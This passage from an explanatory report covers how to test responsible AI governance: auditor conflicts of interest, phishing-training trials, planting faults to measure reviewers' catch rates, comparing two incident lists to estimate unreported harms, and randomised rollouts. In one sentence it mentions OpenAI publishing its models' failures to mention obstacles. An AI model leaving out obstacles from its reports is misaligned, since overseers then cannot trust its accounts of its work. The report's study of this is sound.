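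The researchers introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have found ways to collude with the engineers who checked them.

### Whether the reform would work for AI audits

Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for outside audits has the same conflict of interest, and in every one they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor. This is also true of New York's bias audits and the EU's platform audits. Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could serve one client and threatened to punish false reports, yet 29% of readings were false passes, so the EU's similar limits may not be enough.

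The strongest reason for doubt is that the Gujarat reform relied on a second measurement. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the engineers used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors. An impact ratio is nearly as easy to check. A second auditor who calculates it from the same records should get the same answer and quickly notice an impossible ratio above 1 or scores from a random-number function. Checking AI is easier in one respect, because a company can store its tool's decisions, whereas the smoke the auditor measured is gone by the time the engineers arrive.

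An audit of whether a platform has done enough to protect children is much harder to repeat. Two careful auditors could reach different conclusions without either being wrong. If their pay depended on agreeing, they would have a reason to guess each other's opinion instead of looking closely. Random assignment and fixed fees would still remove the incentive to please the client, but a bonus for accuracy makes sense only where people agree on what counts as accurate.

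Honest audits also need consequences. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the factories that submitted audits. Under Local Law 144, a truthful audit would put pressure on an employer mainly through the threat of a discrimination lawsuit. A new auditor may need months to understand a large AI developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the auditor for more than a year when an audit takes a lot of work to start.

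### Honest error, legal caution and candour

Some bad figures come from mistakes rather than incentives, and the direction of the errors helps to distinguish the two. Honest mistakes by many people should fall on both sides of the true value. In Gujarat, 73% of auditors' particle readings under the old system fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Carelessness alone is very unlikely to produce that pattern.

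Errors in one direction don't prove a motive, though. The British Copilot survey, for example, had no answer option for people who lost time, but that may have been an oversight.

Legal caution can also leave figures missing or vague. Some of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said that privacy and discrimination rules can stop companies from collecting the personal data they need to measure fairness. One worked around this by recording people's pronouns as a rough substitute for their gender. Another described uncertainty about whether doing responsible AI work at all might create legal risk. Legal caution is a poor explanation, though, for a claim of "zero gender or racial bias".

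Critics can make the problem worse by attacking every company that publishes a bad result. OpenAI published its models' failures to mention obstacles. A competitor that never ran such a test has no bad result to publish, so it would get better press if journalists judged companies only on what they admit. Wang and colleagues recommend that the public stop rewarding empty ethics statements, but avoid unduly punishing companies that publicise genuine but unsuccessful efforts.

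In Lyon and Maxwell's model, campaigners punish a company for hiding a bad result it knew about, not for having one. This rule could help, but applying it takes evidence of what the company knew, which campaigners and journalists rarely have but a regulator can demand. Even then, some well-regarded companies would publish nothing unless the law also required them to measure and publish their results.

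## Ways to test whether a governance programme works

A legal duty to publish results is useful only if companies can measure them. Hospitals, crime laboratories and workplace safety researchers have methods for this that a responsible AI programme could copy.

### A training programme tested on results

UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system, trains its staff to recognise phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. In 2023 it tested whether the training changed what staff did. Ho, Mirian and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025).

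A hospital system randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups of about 3,950, and each employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link immediately saw training material, which was a page of tips in two groups and an interactive exercise in the other two. For each type of material, one group got advice about the exact email they had fallen for. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error page. Each of the ten different emails went to some people in every group.

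On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, or about 12.0% of the time compared with 13.8%. The difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of email mattered far more. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of people, while one about holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8%. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

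Without a control group, the hospital system could easily have wrongly concluded that its training was very effective. If it had sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June, the click rate would have fallen from about 31% to 2%.

One reason for the small effect is that few people read the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on later emails than people who received one and didn't finish it. Careful people may be more likely to finish exercises, so a training company that advertised that figure could overstate the benefit of its exercises. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself probably helped, because people who finished the pages of tips did no better than those who didn't.

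Employees also had to take a general security course every year, and on average 83.7% of them were up to date. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken the course and how often they clicked. This part of the study wasn't randomised, and it couldn't detect a benefit that lasts for years, because people trained recently and people trained earlier would both have it. But a lasting benefit seems unlikely, since earlier studies found that scores on security quizzes returned to their old level within four or five months.

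An annual report would normally give the 83.7% completion rate, but raising it to the 99% that Microsoft reports for its own course would probably have changed very little. A completion rate isn't evidence that a course works unless someone has tested the course. One experiment with phishing emails at one employer can't show that responsible AI training is useless, and some courses may be much better than this one.

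Such tests are rare in responsible AI. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work in companies. Of these, 106 relied mainly on interviews, and only two used controlled experiments.

### Planting faults

The phishing test works because the testers know which emails are fake. A company can test its AI reviewers in the same way, by submitting products with faults that it has put there on purpose. Suppose it submits 40 products with one serious fault each, and the reviewers catch 26:

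catch rate = 26 / 40 = 65%

With only 40 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 78%. If the reviewers had caught 260 out of 400, the range would be about 60% to 70%.

The catch rate also gives a rough idea of how many real faults get through. If the reviewers found 130 serious faults in real products during the year, and real faults are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were probably about 200 in all (130 / 0.65), so the reviewers missed about 70. Using the ends of the range, they could have missed between 37 and 130.

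This test depends on realistic faults, but a company that wants a good score can plant obvious ones. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) suggests keeping tests realistic by comparing their results with what happens after release, then improving the tests. For example, if monitoring shows that users misunderstand the working code an AI system writes, developers could start testing whether people can read the code as well as whether it runs. Similarly, the best faults to plant are probably ones that reviewers missed in the past.

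The company should also submit sound products, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 40 faults. Someone outside the review team has to keep a list of the planted products so that none of them reaches customers.

Reviewers may do worse than their managers expect. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* three papers with planted errors, nine of them major. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, the reviewers found an average of between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine. This may understate their ability, since someone who has found three serious errors already has good reason to reject the paper and may stop looking. Planting only one fault in each product avoids this problem.

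Reviewers also behave differently when they know they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016), a crime laboratory, explains that analysts in every American crime laboratory must take regular proficiency tests but know when they are taking one. Its quality staff therefore disguise test samples as real cases. Hund, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that the laboratory submitted 973 of these samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

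### Comparing two reporting channels

A company can plant faults before launch to test how well its reviewers find them. After launch, it can estimate how much harm is happening by comparing two separate sources of reports, such as customer complaints and staff reports.

Suppose customers report 60 incidents in a year and staff report 40, and 12 incidents appear on both lists. The company has seen 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12). Customers reported 12 of the 40 incidents that staff knew about, or 30%. If customers report 30% of all incidents, the 60 they reported imply a total of 200:

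estimated total = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The company has therefore probably seen fewer than half of its incidents. The estimate is rough because it depends on an overlap of only 12, and the true total could plausibly be from about 130 to 330.

Biologists developed this method to count fish, and researchers now use it on official records. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, applied it to deaths from injuries at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national register of deaths had recorded 141, with 98 on both lists. From these counts, the method estimates a total of 246 deaths. When the researchers searched four official registers, they also found 246.

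The perfect match is partly luck, because pairing the inspectorate's records with the public compensation register gave 265. And 246 is only a minimum, since some deaths may be missing from all four registers. But the method came much closer than the inspectorate's own count. If the inspectorate had started recording every known death, its figure would have risen by 44% with no increase in deaths.

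Comparing the totals of the two lists isn't enough, because the totals can be similar even when the lists contain different cases. Gjertsen and colleagues cite an earlier study of tuberculosis deaths in Norway, in which two registers agreed closely on the total. A comparison of individual cases showed that one register had missed about a third of the deaths and included a similar number that didn't belong.

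The formula assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. It also assumes the company can tell when two reports describe the same incident. The table shows what happens when these assumptions fail. In every row, the true total is 200 and the two lists still contain 60 and 40 incidents.

| Situation | Incidents matched on both lists | Estimated total |
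|---|---|---|
| The channels are independent | 12 | 200 |
| Serious incidents tend to reach both channels | 24 | 100 |
| Staff leave out incidents that customers have already reported | 4 | 600 |
| The channels are independent, but the company fails to match four of the 12 shared incidents | 8 | 300 |

The problem in the second row is probably the most common, and it makes the company look better than it is. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that used French health records, strongly recommends using at least three sources, because checking whether two sources are independent always requires a third.

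Comparing two lists can't show how many incidents are missing if one was copied into the other. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) planned to estimate how many accidents were missing from its merged aviation dataset by comparing it with two worldwide lists. The dataset already included both lists, so an overlap would have shown only that the software had read the files. A company would have the same problem if it copied every customer complaint into its staff incident log and then compared the two. The two main public databases of AI incidents are also poorly suited to this comparison, because both rely heavily on news reports and, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes, they define incidents slightly differently.

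A single total can hide whose incidents go unreported. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, compared employers' reports of injuries with workers' insurance claims. They estimated that both sources missed 22.6% of injuries among workers with insecure, badly paid jobs, compared with 15.0% among workers with secure ones. Both sources also missed more of the injuries that needed no medical care than of those that put someone in hospital (18.1% compared with 3.4%). A company could likewise estimate unreported AI incidents separately for serious and minor cases, and for groups such as job applicants who may be afraid to complain.

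An incomplete reporting channel can still be very useful for finding new kinds of harm. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, which helped reveal heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination. Regulators issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

### Introducing a review in random order

Neither method shows whether the programme itself reduces harm, because that requires comparing outcomes with what would have happened without it. Companies often can't introduce a new review process everywhere at once. If they choose the order at random, the departments still waiting become a control group. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

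In this invented example, 30 departments use AI to make decisions about customers. Ten departments start the new review in the second quarter, ten in the third and ten in the fourth. Each quarter, inspectors check a random sample of decisions from every department and count the errors per thousand.

| Quarter | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 28, with review | 36 | 36 |
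| 3 | 24, with review | 24, with review | 32 |
| 4 | 20, with review | 20, with review | 20, with review |

In the second and third quarters, departments with the review had 8 fewer errors per thousand decisions than those still waiting for it, so the review's effect was about 8. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 20, because Group A's error rate fell from 40 to 20. Errors were already falling by about 4 a quarter, perhaps because the AI tools were improving, so that figure is too high.

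The inspectors' sample is essential. Suppose the company had instead counted the errors that staff reported, and the review had also taught staff to report more of them. In the second quarter, Group A, which had the review, made 28 errors per thousand and reported three quarters of them, or 21. The other groups made 36 and reported a quarter, or 9. Group A would seem to have more than twice as many errors as the others, though it had 22% fewer. A manager who saw only the reported figures might cancel a programme that was working.

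*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for randomised trials, several of which would help here. It covers trials of how access to AI affects people's performance, but much of its advice would suit a trial of a governance programme too:

- Choose one main measure of success before collecting any data, and write down how the project might fail. A review might fail because teams avoid it, for example.
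- Randomise whole groups when people might influence each other. If a reviewer in one team gives advice to a friend in another, both teams improve and the review's effect looks smaller than it is.
- Record who actually received the treatment, since people don't always follow the plan, as when METR's software developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI.
- For a new claim about cause and effect, require a result that chance would produce less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%.

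The strict threshold would be hard for most companies to meet, because the number of departments limits how precise the result can be. The guidance is also new, and nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research.

It includes a useful template for reporting results. A claim should state who took part, what they received, how much the outcome changed, what the comparison was and how long the study lasted. The phishing result fits this template. Among employees of one hospital system, training lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with an error page, over eight months. "99% of employees completed the course" doesn't fit because it has no outcome or comparison.

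### What a reader should find beside a figure

Most published figures don't come from trials, but readers can still judge them if the company gives a few details. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* argues that a valid measurement must specify the concept, the context, the metric and how the cases examined relate to the wider population. Six details cover most of this for a company's own figures. The table applies them to the invented test in which reviewers caught 26 of 40 planted faults.

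| Detail | What the company could write |
|---|---|
| Definition | A reviewer catches a fault by describing it in the written review. A general warning doesn't count. |
| Denominator | 40 faulty products, submitted among 1,250 real ones |
| Period | January to June |
| Who measured it | The internal audit team, which doesn't report to the head of reviews |
| What it left out | Software bought from other companies, and three planted products that reviewers recognised as tests |
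| What would count as failure | Catching fewer than 30 of the 40, a limit set before the test began |

Readers can see from the last row that the reviewers failed. Without that row, the company could call 65% "a strong result for a demanding test".

Companies leave out a pass mark set in advance more than any other detail, probably because it is the most awkward. A team that waits until after the test to decide what counts as success can nearly always claim it succeeded. The phishing trial had no published pass mark either, but it had a control group, so readers can judge for themselves whether a difference of 1.7 points is worth the cost.

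### Cost, confidentiality and rare harms

If each planted product takes ten hours to prepare, 40 of them take 400 hours. Reviewing them would take less work, since 40 cases is less than 2% of the nearly 2,500 that Microsoft's reviewers handled in a year. Large tests of AI models cost more. Weidinger and colleagues report that running one broad set of tests on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone. They argue for shared tools and public institutions, which would spread such costs. A regulator could also write one set of planted faults for many companies, so that their catch rates could be compared.

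The main drawback of a staggered introduction is that some departments have to work without a review for months, which would be hard to justify for a product that could injure people. A company could review its riskiest products from the start and randomise the rest, but the result would then apply only to the less risky ones.

Confidentiality is an obstacle, but companies can often work around it. They can publish the catch rate for each broad type of fault, which would reveal much less to attackers than the exact faults that reviewers missed. Comparing two lists of incidents may require matching personal records. Gjertsen and colleagues could do this accurately because every permanent resident of Norway has an identification number, but they first needed approval from several authorities. A company without such numbers would have to match incidents by their descriptions and would make more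 mistakes.

Rare harms are the hardest to test for. A trial would need about 470,000 uses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a review process halves a risk of one serious harm in 10,000 uses. Most organisations will never have that many uses, and they shouldn't wait for enough people to be hurt to measure the effect.

Planted faults are the better test for rare harms, because the company can create as many examples of a dangerous fault as it needs. They show whether reviewers would notice the fault, which is what the company most needs to know before an accident, but they do not show that the programme prevents harm.

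### Organisations that have published such tests

UC San Diego Health published a test of its own training despite an unflattering result. The Houston laboratory published figures from its planted samples, but those figures (973, 901 and 51) show how the programme ran and aren't error rates. Norwegian and Swedish researchers have estimated how many injuries official registers miss.

Nothing comparable seems to be public for a company's responsible AI reviews. Companies and outside testers do publish the results of attacks on AI models, but those attacks test the product and its safeguards. The results don't show how often a company's reviewers would notice a faulty product and stop it.

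Planting faults would be the easiest test for a company to start with, because it needs no control group or record matching. The company would also control the timing and could fix any weaknesses before publishing. That would be a reasonable compromise if it published the catch rates from both before and after the fixes.
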